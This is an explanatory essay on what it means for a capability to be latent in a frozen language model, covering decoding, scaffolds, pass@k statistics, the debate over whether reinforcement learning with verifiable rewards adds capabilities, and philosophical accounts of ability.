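# What it means for a capability to be already latent in a frozen model

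## Frozen models, scaffolds and the claim that scaffolding only elicits

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the program is good at predicting how the text in its training data continues. The developers then stop adjusting the weights, and people start using the model. From then on the model is frozen, meaning that it uses the same weights for every answer.

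Engineers have kept improving the performance of frozen models by building software around them. The software can write a more careful prompt, connect the model to a search engine, or run it a hundred times on one problem and keep the best attempt. Scores rise, sometimes by a lot, without any change to the weights. Some people hold that the software only brings out what the model could already do, so the capability was latent in it. Others hold that the model and the software together can do things the model never could alone. The disagreement is partly empirical, but much of it depends on what "could already do" means.

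### How a frozen model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a list of tokens (the prompt), it computes one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The weights do nothing else, and the same prompt gives the same scores.

Turning scores into text takes two more steps, and the weights play no part in either. First, the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. If the scores are z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of token i is

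$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where T is a setting called the temperature. The exponentials make every probability positive, and the division makes them add up to one. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5 the favourite climbs to 87%, and at temperature 2 it falls to 51%. Very high temperatures flatten the distribution until the output stops making sense: Machine Learning Mastery's *How LLMs Choose Their Words* gives "Today's weather is so delicious" as the sort of sentence to expect at a temperature of 10.

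Second, some rule has to pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Random sampling draws from the distribution, so in the toy example the second token comes up about one time in four at temperature 1. Top-k sampling is one compromise, drawing only from the k highest-scoring tokens. The program then appends the chosen token to the list, runs the model again on the longer list, and repeats this until the model produces a token that marks the end.

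With random sampling, the same prompt can lead to a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next. Small risks of error also add up over a long output. If each of 200 tokens has a 99% chance of being acceptable, and no later token repairs an earlier mistake, the whole answer is acceptable only about 13% of the time. This is one reason checking and retrying can help so much.

It is not obvious where the model ends. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) identify the model with the function from tokens to scores. They count the tokenizer (the code that cuts text into tokens), the temperature and the sampling rule as background conditions, like the lighting during an eye test. They admit that this choice is largely conventional. On this definition, nobody has ever had a conversation with a bare model, because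 other software is always needed to turn the scores into text.

### Scaffold, evaluator, elicitation

A scaffold, in the wider sense, is the software surrounding the model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists its parts as prompts, memory, tools and control logic, and notes that many people now call the same thing a harness. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) defines a scaffold more abstractly, as any algorithm that can call the model as a subroutine. It describes a scaffold as keeping a record between calls and using earlier answers to choose later questions, which a single run of the model cannot do.

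Suppose a programmer asks for a function that counts the days between two dates, and the model writes one that ignores leap years. The scaffold saves this code to a file and runs tests on it. One test fails because the function returns 365 days instead of 366 for 1 January 2024 to 1 January 2025. The scaffold pastes the code and the failure message into a new prompt and calls the model again. The second version passes, and the scaffold returns it to the programmer. The model only continued two pieces of text. The scaffold ran the code, carried the error message from one call to the next, and stopped when the tests passed. The tests served as the evaluator, which is the program or person that scores the outputs and so determines which ones are kept.

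Real coding agents work in much this way, though feedback does not always help them as much as the story suggests. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, gave an agent four rounds at each of 55 real software bugs, using two models from Anthropic's Claude family. In some runs the later rounds started with no word of the previous attempt, in others with the previous patch, and in others with the patch and a list of the tests that still failed. The three conditions produced no detectable difference, and the gain from each extra round shrank toward zero. (The bugs left over for later rounds were also fewer and harder, so the shrinking gain is difficult to interpret.)

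Elicitation means getting a model to show a capability it already has. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) considers a model that can solve a task but does not show this ability when prompted, and examines when further training will bring it out. It excludes gains from tools and scaffolds, as well as very large training runs that teach a model something new. At least in this paper, then, a scaffold's contribution is separate from what training can elicit.

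A clean case of elicitation comes from *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several articles. Asked which of two bands formed first, Qwen3-32B answered "Marcy Playground was formed first", and the standard scorer marked this wrong because the reference answer was just "Marcy Playground". Such errors were common enough that the 32B model scored below the much smaller Qwen3-8B until the researchers changed the scorer. A scaffold that trimmed the answers would have raised the larger model's score without giving it new knowledge or skills.

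### Two readings of "only elicits"

"Scaffolding only elicits" can mean that the scaffold left the weights unchanged. This weak reading is true by definition, since code that changed the weights would not count as a scaffold. Researchers often freeze the weights deliberately. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a model proposes edits to its own scaffold while the weights and evaluator stay fixed throughout, so any change in score has to come from the edits. *DarwinX* (2026), which evolves scaffolds by selection, describes freezing the model as "a methodological control, not a claim about where capability should come from".

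On the strong reading, the claim that scaffolding only elicits means that the model already had the capability it displays before anyone built the scaffold. The picture in Bobadilla-Suarez et al. helps explain this.

In it, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compare the weights to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop. A sharper tool lets the same hands reach further, but rearranging the workshop doesn't make the hands more dexterous. Everyone agrees that the hands have not changed. On the strong reading, the hands could also already make whatever leaves the workshop.

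Getting from the weak reading to the strong one requires an extra premise, that the model does whatever the whole system does. This premise would fail if a scaffold called the model, discarded its output and printed a correct answer that a person had stored in a file. The score would go from zero to perfect with the weights unchanged, yet the model would have contributed nothing. Few real scaffolds come near this, but many contribute something of their own, such as a search index, a calculator or a well-chosen procedure, and we can't tell how much from the fact that the weights stayed fixed.

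Writers nevertheless switch from one reading to the other without saying so. AISafety.info's *What is scaffolding?*, an introduction for newcomers, defines scaffolding as code that people build around a language model "in order to augment its capabilities", and adds that this does not usually include code that alters the model's internals. This is the weak reading, and "augment" even suggests that the scaffold adds something. Two paragraphs later, the article recommends using scaffolds in safety testing, arguing that the danger depends on language models' "latent capabilities", which are hard to draw out with prompts alone. It now treats the capabilities as already present in the model rather than added by the scaffold. The practical advice is sound on either reading, which may be why the change is easy to miss.

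Some evidence favours the strong reading. Kim and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B predict the criminal charges in 100 legal cases, first with a basic harness and then with an optimised one. The share of single attempts that succeeded rose by 25 percentage points, but the share of cases the model got right at least once in 64 attempts rose by only 3 points, from 53% to 56%. Most of the improvement came from the model succeeding more often on cases it could already sometimes get right, and it seems fair to call that elicitation.

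Gai and colleagues give a mathematical argument against the claim that scaffolding only elicits what a model can already do. It concerns a network of points joined by one-way arrows, where the problem is to determine whether any route leads from one given point to another. Suppose the model can only look up whether a single arrow exists. A scaffold can keep a list of the points reached so far, ask the model about the arrows leading out of each, and add new points until it finds the target or runs out. Together they solve the problem for any network. Under a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer (the standard design for language models) of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve it in every case by itself, even with a short written chain of reasoning. It would therefore be odd to say that route-finding was latent in a model that only looks up arrows.

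How far this applies to actual language models is less clear. The same researchers ran Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on competition mathematics in a scaffold that makes 85 calls. Some calls propose solutions independently, and the others write new solutions by drawing on the earlier ones. The system solved 43.6% of the problems. When they trained the same model on records of those runs to do the work in a single pass, it levelled off near 36%. A larger model, with 4 billion parameters, closed the gap. In a separate experiment on arithmetic, a longer chain of reasoning also closed the gap. A defender of the strong reading can therefore reply that the scaffold let the model do more computation, and that the model could already do each of the 85 steps.

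Most disputed cases fall between those of the legal charges and the arrows. One HotpotQA question depended on who produced the film *Blow Out*. With the original harness, Qwen3-8B searched once, then searched again with essentially the same question. In 128 attempts it never retrieved the article on George Litto, the producer, and it reported that the producer was not mentioned. The revised harness used the second search to look up the name found in the first. It retrieved the article in 125 of 128 attempts, and 122 attempts ended in the right answer. Kim and colleagues treat this as a case where the harness gave the model access to evidence it could not reach before. It is less clear whether the capability was the model's. Qwen3-8B could evidently read the article and answer once it had it, but the better search procedure came from a far stronger model, Claude Opus 5, which wrote the candidate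 harnesses.

There is also evidence that scaffolds have limits. *SIA* (2026), a method that updates both scaffold and weights, reports that on a task of writing fast code for graphics chips, training led the model to designs it had never produced under any scaffold. That result covers only the scaffolds the researchers tried. Even if it held for every scaffold, it would not settle the strong reading, because scaffolds might still supply other capabilities.

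If the strong reading holds, one thorough round of testing establishes what a model can do until it is retrained. If it fails, a new scaffold can make those results out of date. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that current safety frameworks schedule re-tests around training and so would miss the change. The strong reading also matters for whether a system that rewrites only its scaffold has a fixed ceiling. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues derive such a ceiling by assuming that the frozen weights limit quality.

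### Three requirements for any answer

Harding and Sharadin set three requirements for any account of what a model is able to do, and these can be used to judge competing definitions of "latent". Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries.

The first requirement is reliability. If Kevin judges one vase correctly, he may have been lucky, but the more vases he gets right, the better the evidence that he has the ability. The machine example is a hypothetical program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random with equal probability. UNIFORM has a tiny chance of producing any answer that a language model has ever given, but that doesn't mean it can practise law. How reliable a system must be depends on the capability. For something harmful, such as producing hate speech, a single success may be worrying enough.

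An account must also separate competence from performance, because the phrase "latent capability" would otherwise make no sense. This requirement gives the strong reading some initial support. Kevin keeps his eye for porcelain when someone dims the lights, even though he stops showing it. Similarly, a few worked examples in the prompt, a request to reason step by step, another sampling rule or even another way of cutting text into tokens can raise a model's score considerably. Harding and Sharadin think these changes affect how the capability is elicited and leave the capability itself unchanged. But when the surrounding software becomes complex enough, for instance by chaining many model calls together, they think it appropriate to treat the result as a new model.

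The third requirement is that success must not be a coincidence. Kevin might score perfectly because he has seen every vase before and remembers the labels, or because the forgeries in this collection happen to be the battered ones. A user might tell a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then ask for 23 + 34. The model prints 57, which is correct, but this is not evidence that it can add. Real cases are subtler. Harding and Sharadin cite work showing that BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of logical inference largely by following crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples designed so that these rules would fail.

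Scaffolds raise the same worry, because the shortcut may be in the software. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), automatically built scaffolds raised the small model GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy by 0.275, from 0.488, on questions that the builder had never seen. The best of them beat the larger GPT-5.4 on all four benchmarks, though the larger model ran without a scaffold, so the comparison favours the small one. On BigToM, a benchmark that tests reasoning about what characters in a story believe, the score reached 1.00. *AI4AI at Test-Time* attributes this to an explicit shortcut in BigToM that a scaffold can exploit consistently. Success on unseen questions rules out memorised answers, but it does not show that the system reasons about beliefs, let alone that the small model could do so before it had a scaffold.

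The first two requirements are in tension. Reliability requires repeated success, while the distinction between competence and performance allows a model to have a capability even if it repeatedly fails in ordinary use. The obvious way to satisfy both is to require reliable success under suitable conditions, but much then depends on which conditions count as suitable, because a prompt that contains the answer will make almost any model reliable.

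## Success by sampling, from any nonzero chance to k tries

Under the least demanding definition, a frozen model has a latent capability if there is any chance that it will produce a correct output, regardless of how reliable it is or whether the conditions are suitable. People who work with sampled outputs easily come to hold this view. When a model fails ninety-nine times and succeeds on the hundredth with the same weights, it seems natural to say that it had the capability all along.

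### Any nonzero chance

Any nonzero chance of success is too weak a test, because softmax never gives a token a probability of zero. A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so after any prompt, the model has a positive probability of writing any string that its vocabulary can spell, up to its maximum output length. These strings include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if a short enough proof exists. Computers round very small numbers to zero, but whether a model has a capability shouldn't depend on rounding.

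A nonzero chance of success means little, because even UNIFORM, the imaginary program that picks every token at random, has one on nearly every task. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and a correct answer takes 200 of them, UNIFORM writes that answer with a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. If a trillion different wordings were also correct, the probability would rise to about 1 in 10⁹⁸⁸. Harding and Sharadin conclude that very few ability claims are true of UNIFORM, but the nonzero-chance criterion makes nearly all of them true and gives UNIFORM the same list of capabilities as the best current model.

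The criterion would also count every gain from a scaffold as elicitation, whatever the scaffold does, because the bare model already had some chance of writing the same text unaided. For the same reason, training could never add a capability.

Some decoding rules make certain outputs impossible. Greedy decoding gives only one output for each prompt, so every other string has zero probability. Nucleus sampling (top-p) is less drastic. It keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to some share, say 95%, and drops the rest.

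In the toy vocabulary with scores 2, 1 and 0, the two leading tokens cover 91% of the probability at temperature 1, so a 95% rule keeps the third token as well. At temperature 0.6 the probabilities become 82%, 15% and 3%. The two leading tokens now cover 97%, so the rule drops the third. A correct answer that needs the third token is therefore possible at temperature 1 but impossible at 0.6, with the same weights, prompt and cut-off. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the same temperature of 0.6 and 95% cut-off to measure which problems models can solve.

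The size of the probability has to matter, because judging a model by its full distribution, before any cut-off, again implies that every model can do everything. That approach would fit Harding and Sharadin's view that the sampling rule is a background condition, however.

### Success within k tries

The usual repair is to fix a number of tries, k, and ask whether at least one of them succeeds. Let p be the success probability on one task. A single try fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, meaning that each starts from the same prompt with fresh random draws, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

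$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With p = 1%, 69 tries give an even chance of at least one success, and 300 tries give about 95%. For small p, reaching an even chance takes roughly 0.69/p tries.

For a benchmark of N tasks, each with its own success probability, pass@k is the average:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

The average success rate within k tries depends on how the chances of success are spread across tasks. Suppose model A has a 50% chance on each of two tasks, while model B always solves one of them and never solves the other. Both score 50% with a single try. With ten tries, model A reaches 99.9% and model B is still at 50%.

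Drawing exactly k samples per task gives a noisy estimate, so Yue and colleagues draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute the share of all possible groups of k samples that would contain at least one correct sample:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If one sample in 128 is correct, for example, the estimate for 64 tries is 50%.

Yue and colleagues use pass@k to judge whether a model has a capability. If any of the k samples is correct, they treat the problem as one the model can potentially solve. This test misses any knowledge in the weights that never appears in a sample. A success on a long, checkable task is fairly convincing evidence of the capability, but a failure is harder to interpret.

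If a model fails on all k tries, we can be 95% confident that its chance of success on each try, p, is below about 3/k. This is called the rule of three. The chance of k failures in a row is (1 − p)ᵏ, which equals 5% when k × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/k.

After 128 failures, the bound is still about 2.3%. A task with p = 1% would produce 128 straight failures 28% of the time, yet 300 fresh tries would very probably solve it. Kim and colleagues made only 64 attempts per case when they had a model predict criminal charges, so the cases they counted as out of reach may include some that the model gets right nearly one time in twenty.

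### Chains of steps and the threshold at 128 tries

Much of the argument over pass@k concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In this training method, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more probable. Unlike a scaffold, RLVR changes the weights, but it raises the same question. When the score goes up, has the model gained a capability, or has training brought out one that the base model (the model before this training) already had?

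In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that RLVR can create new capabilities. They say a model lacks a capability if it fails despite exhaustive sampling, which in practice means 128 samples. They put tasks with a success probability below about 0.023, the rule-of-three bound, in the "null set". Tasks at 0.125 or above go in the "feasible set", because eight tries then yield at least one correct answer on average. At 0.125, however, all eight tries still fail 34% of the time. Tasks between the two thresholds are "transitional".

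They explain how training moves a task from the null set to the feasible set by multiplying the success probabilities of its steps. Suppose a task needs five steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.3, independently of the others. It completes the task with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.7, the model completes the task with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so the task becomes feasible even though the model never practised the whole of it.

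To test this, they invented four algebraic systems that models could not have memorised. In one, loosely based on the Enigma cipher machine, each element is a group of three letters. Combining two elements means adding the letters position by position and starting again at A after Z, so A,C,Z combined with B,B,C gives B,D,B. The other systems use coded moves along a line, knitting instructions that cancel when opposites meet, and a Rubik's cube. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on 12,800 single-operation problems, then tested them on 800 problems that chained two to five operations.

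Of the tasks that a base model had failed on all 128 attempts, 22.6% reached the feasible set after training, and the mean success rate in this group was 0.60. Success on whole chains correlated with the product of the success rates on the individual steps, at between 0.69 and 0.96. But Llama and Gemma models got noticeably worse at some single steps they had previously mastered.

This is good evidence that practice on single steps can make longer chains workable, and a jump from no successes in 128 tries to a success rate of 0.60 is much too large to be luck. One detail fits the explanation less well. The average reward during training, which here measures success on single steps, began near zero. So for some models the steps themselves may have been rare at the start, and training may have done more than sharpen them. (Or the models may just have failed to put their answers in the required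 format.)

The five-step example shows why zero successes in 128 tries would not prove that the chains were beyond the base model. If the model succeeds on each try with probability 0.0024, all 128 tries fail with probability (1 − 0.0024)¹²⁸, or about 0.73, so it succeeds at least once about 27% of the time. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' statement that a success probability of 0.0024 results in zero successes in 128 tries. With 1,000 tries, the chance of at least one success rises to 91%. The table gives this chance for a five-step chain at three levels of skill.

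| Success per step | 1 try | 8 tries | 128 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.24% | 2% | 27% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 22% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 77% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

On this arithmetic, training from 0.3 to 0.7 per step cuts the number of tries needed for an even chance from about 285 to about 4. That is a large practical gain, but whether it counts as a new capability depends on how many tries the tester allows. For longer chains this matters less. Twenty steps at 0.3 each succeed about three times in 100 billion, and "incapable" is then a fair description under any budget that anyone will pay for. (All of this assumes that the model works through the chain unaided. Checking each step as the model produces it changes the arithmetic completely.)

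### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Yue and colleagues used the same measure as Wang and colleagues and reached the opposite conclusion. They compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using up to 1,024 samples per problem. They gave the base models no worked examples, to keep the comparison even. With one try, the trained models were clearly better. As k grew into the tens and hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems at 128 tries than its trained version.

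In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves for 450 steps with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved before and after training.

| Problems | One try, before | One try, after | 256 tries, before | 256 tries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, used in training | 9.9 | 42.5 | 67.2 | 64.3 |
| Omni-MATH, held back for testing | 10.2 | 28.3 | 69.1 | 63.9 |
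| MATH500 | 34.5 | 76.3 | 96.2 | 95.4 |

The single-try score more than doubles in every row, while coverage at 256 tries falls a little. That fall may not be inevitable, since one of the six algorithms Yue and colleagues compared (Reinforce++) ended 0.5 to 0.6 points above the base model at 256 tries on all three sets of problems. Differences that small could be noise, so the better-supported finding is that the single-try score rises sharply while coverage barely changes.

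They also compared which problems each model solved. On AIME24, a set of 30 hard contest questions, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the base model's 23. Of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) repeated the pass@k test on two smaller Qwen models and also found that training improved accuracy but did not increase coverage at high k.

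Yue and colleagues also measured perplexity, or how surprising a text is to a model. For example, a perplexity of 1.2 means that the model gives each next token a probability of about 83%, as a geometric average. For two AIME24 problems, the trained model's solutions had about the same low perplexity under the base model as the solutions the base model was most likely to write. They infer that the trained model's reasoning paths were already in the base model's distribution.

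Two problems are a small sample, and the phrase "already in the distribution" needs care. A particular 1,000-token solution with a perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of about 1 in 10⁷⁹, and almost any long text that a model writes is also extremely improbable. Pass@k depends on the combined probability of all the correct solutions, which perplexity doesn't measure.

Training can raise a model's single-try score while reducing its coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once in many tries. Wang and colleagues propose that this happens because training pushes some problems towards certain success and others towards certain failure, which fits the formula. Suppose the base model has a 10% chance on each of ten problems. After training, it has a 90% chance on seven of them and a 1 in 10,000 chance on the other three. The single-try score rises from 10% to 63%, but coverage at 256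 tries drops from nearly 100% to about 71%.

Real curves can look like this. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares ProRL, a model that went through prolonged reinforcement learning, with its base model. On a leg-counting task ProRL solved 28% of the questions with one attempt and only 30% with 1,024. The base model went from 4% to 40%. (On hard graph-colouring problems, ProRL solved 96% with one attempt against 12%, so narrowness can be a good bargain.)

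There is also a reason to expect RLVR to stay within the base model's range. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain it with the quantity that GRPO uses to decide how strongly to reinforce each solution in a group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

Here rᵢ is 1 if solution i is correct and 0 otherwise, r̄ is the group average, σᵣ is the standard deviation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every solution in the group fails, every Aᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a success rate of 0.0024 on the five-step chain, all eight solutions in a group fail 98% of the time, compared with 6% for a single step with a success rate of 0.3. By training on single steps, Wang and colleagues therefore gave the algorithm a learning signal that it would mostly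 have lacked if trained directly on the chains. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) states the general view that, without some outside source of exploration, ordinary RLVR can only "exploit, preserve, or collapse" what the base distribution already contains.

Several groups nevertheless report gains at high k. The largest average gain comes from Cai and colleagues. They sorted problems by how many samples a model needed before its first success, up to 256. In each of three rounds, they picked ten problems that the model could barely solve and ten just beyond its reach, and trained the model on a teacher's written solutions to these before continuing with GRPO. Across five models, coverage at 256 tries rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions were an outside source of new reasoning, so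 this gain is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding that training on a stronger model's solutions expands coverage.

*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) is a more direct challenge. It tested whether a model that reads images and text could find routes through mazes. On the longer mazes, the base model's coverage stayed at 0% up to 512 tries. After RLVR, the model succeeded on about 10% of mazes with two turns. The two models' curves therefore did not cross within 512 tries, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.6% on the base model's chance of solving each maze per try. The base model may have had little earlier training relevant to mazes, whereas Qwen2.5 probably saw a great deal of mathematics.

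*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) falls in between. It tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during RLVR, though the model increasingly lost others. These gains need a control, because a problem with a 0.2% success probability fails 256 times in a row 60% of the time, and 256 new attempts would then solve it at least once 40% of the time without any training. A second experiment avoids this difficulty by comparing overall coverage. When training used only problems on which eight attempts had all failed, coverage at 256 tries rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. If rewards work as in the formula above, some of those training problems must have produced an occasional success later.

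Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of k. The base model's chance of solving the five-step chain in one try is 0.0024, well below the threshold of 0.023, so Wang and colleagues would put the chain in the null set and count success after training as a new capability. Yue and colleagues run some of their benchmarks to 1,024 tries, which would give the base model a 92% chance of solving the chain at least once, and they would say that it was within reach from the start. Both groups would be applying their own rules correctly to the same weights.

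Yue and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They note that even uniform sampling of tokens would produce the correct reasoning if k were astronomically large, but say their base models succeed with 128 or 1,024 tries, well within practical limits. I think this is a reasonable way to exclude UNIFORM, but it makes what counts as a model's capability depend on the price of computing.

### Fixed budgets on unsolved mathematics

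The price matters more when a single try costs hundreds of dollars. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, presents a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). All were unsolved as of August 2026. To solve a problem, a model has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Five models each had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

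Epoch AI separately counted every attempt it had made with Astra, including those with larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Astra had solved five problems at least once. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
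| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra could solve two or five of these problems, depending on the number of tries and the spending limit for each one. The successful attempts on problems 548 and 571 each cost more than $300, so the benchmark's limit would have cut both off. The pass@k formula has no separate term for the spending limit, but p, the chance that a single try succeeds, depends on it.

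Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper behind the benchmark, that Astra also disproved problem 1 during the benchmark run. The problem is a conjecture from 1931 about sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software metered its spending at the rates of a cheaper model. At the real prices the attempt cost $405, which was $105 over the limit, so they left it out of the score.

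Astra made 172 further attempts on 56 other problems, between two and five on each, and all failed. These failures show very little about any single problem, since even a success probability of 60% would produce three straight failures about 6% of the time. Taken together, they put the average success probability per attempt below about 1.7%, by the rule of three. Likewise, for the models that scored zero, 68 failures are consistent with an average success probability of up to 4.4% per problem, or an average of three solved problems per run, which is more than Astra's official score. Astra's repeated successes on problems 74 and 126 are stronger evidence that it differs from those models.

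By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's running record, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by anyone, many of them through a large collection of proofs that OpenAI had released that month. Epoch AI keeps these solutions separate from its own results. Adamczewski and Bloom describe announced solutions in general as "a numerator without a denominator". If nobody knows how many attempts failed, a success shows only that p was above zero, which is also true of UNIFORM.

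### Lucky guesses and recognising the right answer

Nobody writes a valid Lean proof of an open conjecture by accident, and a program that passes a thorough set of tests is also unlikely to be a fluke, but a short answer can be right by chance. In a second version of Harding and Sharadin's 57 example, the user tells the model to output a random number between 50 and 60 and then asks for 23 + 34. With 30 tries, the model would print 57 at least once about 94% of the time.

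Answers to AIME questions are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would have a pass@1 of 0.1% but a pass@1,024 of 64%. With 1,024 guesses per question, it would guess correctly at least once on about 19 of the 30 AIME24 questions, the same number that the trained model solved in the comparison by Yue and colleagues.

That doesn't mean their model was guessing. They removed the 12 AIME24 questions that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning, and the curves kept their shape. They also read the written reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had answered 25 such questions correctly, and at least one solution was sound for 24 of them. On the filtered AIME24, the count was 5 out of 6 for the base model, leaving aside an ambiguous case,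 and 4 out of 6 for the trained model.

Even reading the reasoning is not foolproof. Yue and colleagues print two solutions by the base model as examples of correct reasoning on hard AIME24 questions, chosen by hand from 2,048 samples. One concerns a town of 900 residents and four kinds of possession. The numbers of owners are 195, 367, 562 and 900, exactly 437 residents own two of the things, and exactly 234 own three. The question is how many own all four. The four counts add up to 2,024, and the correct equation is

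$$2024 - 437 - 2\times 234 - 3X = 900$$

which gives X = 73. The model's solution has 1,924 for the sum, which is 100 too low. It then subtracts 805 where it should subtract 437 + 468 = 905, which is also 100 too low. The two mistakes cancel and the answer comes out as 73. The model was clearly close to the right method, so this is no blind guess, but the correct answer owes something to luck.

Pass@k is also useful in practice only if someone can tell which try is correct. Yue and colleagues deliberately leave this out because they want to find the limits of a model's reasoning, whatever its practical use. They contrast pass@k with methods such as majority voting, which picks the most common answer and can miss a correct one. At a success probability of 0.0024, a thousand tries contain two or three correct answers on average and more than 990 wrong ones. Voting fails if any wrong answer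 comes up more often than the right one. A proof checker identifies the successes in the Erdős benchmark, and an answer key does so on AIME, but nobody has an answer key for a question they actually need answered.

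## Reachability under some prompt

Counting tries keeps the prompt fixed and varies only the random draws. But people who get a bad answer from a language model usually reword the question before they conclude that the model can't do the task. This suggests another criterion, that a frozen model has a capability if it succeeds reliably under some prompt.

Harding and Sharadin call a slightly broader version the "orthodox analysis", after a long-standing account of the word "can" in philosophy. For a model M and a capability φ, it amounts to

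$$M \text{ is able to } \varphi_c \iff \exists B:\ \text{under } B,\ M \text{ reliably succeeds at } \varphi_c \text{ across queries } q$$

The subscript c specifies which queries to ask and what counts as a success. For adding two-digit numbers, a query is a pair such as 23 and 34, and success means printing the sum. B is a set of background conditions, which here include the prompt, the temperature and the sampling rule. B could also include a whole scaffold, but the difficulties already appear with prompts alone.

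The word "reliably" makes this criterion stricter than requiring only a nonzero chance of success. UNIFORM no longer counts as having nearly every capability, because it ignores its prompt, so no prompt can raise its chance of success.

Harding and Sharadin think that this is what machine-learning practitioners usually mean by a capability, and it is easy to see why. A single failure proves little, because a model that fails under one prompt may succeed when the prompt includes a few worked examples. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse. If one gets a model to write a convincing phishing email, nobody supposes that the model learned to write such emails from the jailbreak. A single success also seems to show that the model has the capability, since it has just done the task.

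The analysis also affects how to compare models. HELM, a framework for testing language models, uses the same prompts for every model and by design avoids "model-specific incantations". Harding and Sharadin object that one wording may hamper some models more than others, much as bad lighting hampers some people more than others. They would look for the conditions that suit each model best, as the orthodox analysis recommends, so long as those conditions don't do the task for the model.

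### Prompts that carry the answer

In Harding and Sharadin's main objection to the orthodox analysis, a user tells a model to output 57 and then asks it for 23 + 34. As it stands, this case doesn't quite refute the analysis. Only 38 of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers add up to 57, so a model that follows the instruction gets about 0.5% of two-digit additions right, which is not reliable success across queries.

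However, Harding and Sharadin define a prompting strategy as any function from queries to model inputs, so the prompt may change with the query. Suppose a short program takes the two numbers, adds them, and writes "Whatever I ask, output" followed by the sum. The model then gets all 8,100 pairs right by copying the sum. Suitable background conditions exist, so on the orthodox analysis the model can add. Harding and Sharadin call conditions like these "gerrymandered".

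Requiring one fixed template for all queries would not be enough to show that a model can add, because the template could include a table of all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers. The model would then only need to find the right row, which is a different skill from addition. At roughly six tokens per entry, the table takes about 50,000 tokens, well within the context limits of many current models.

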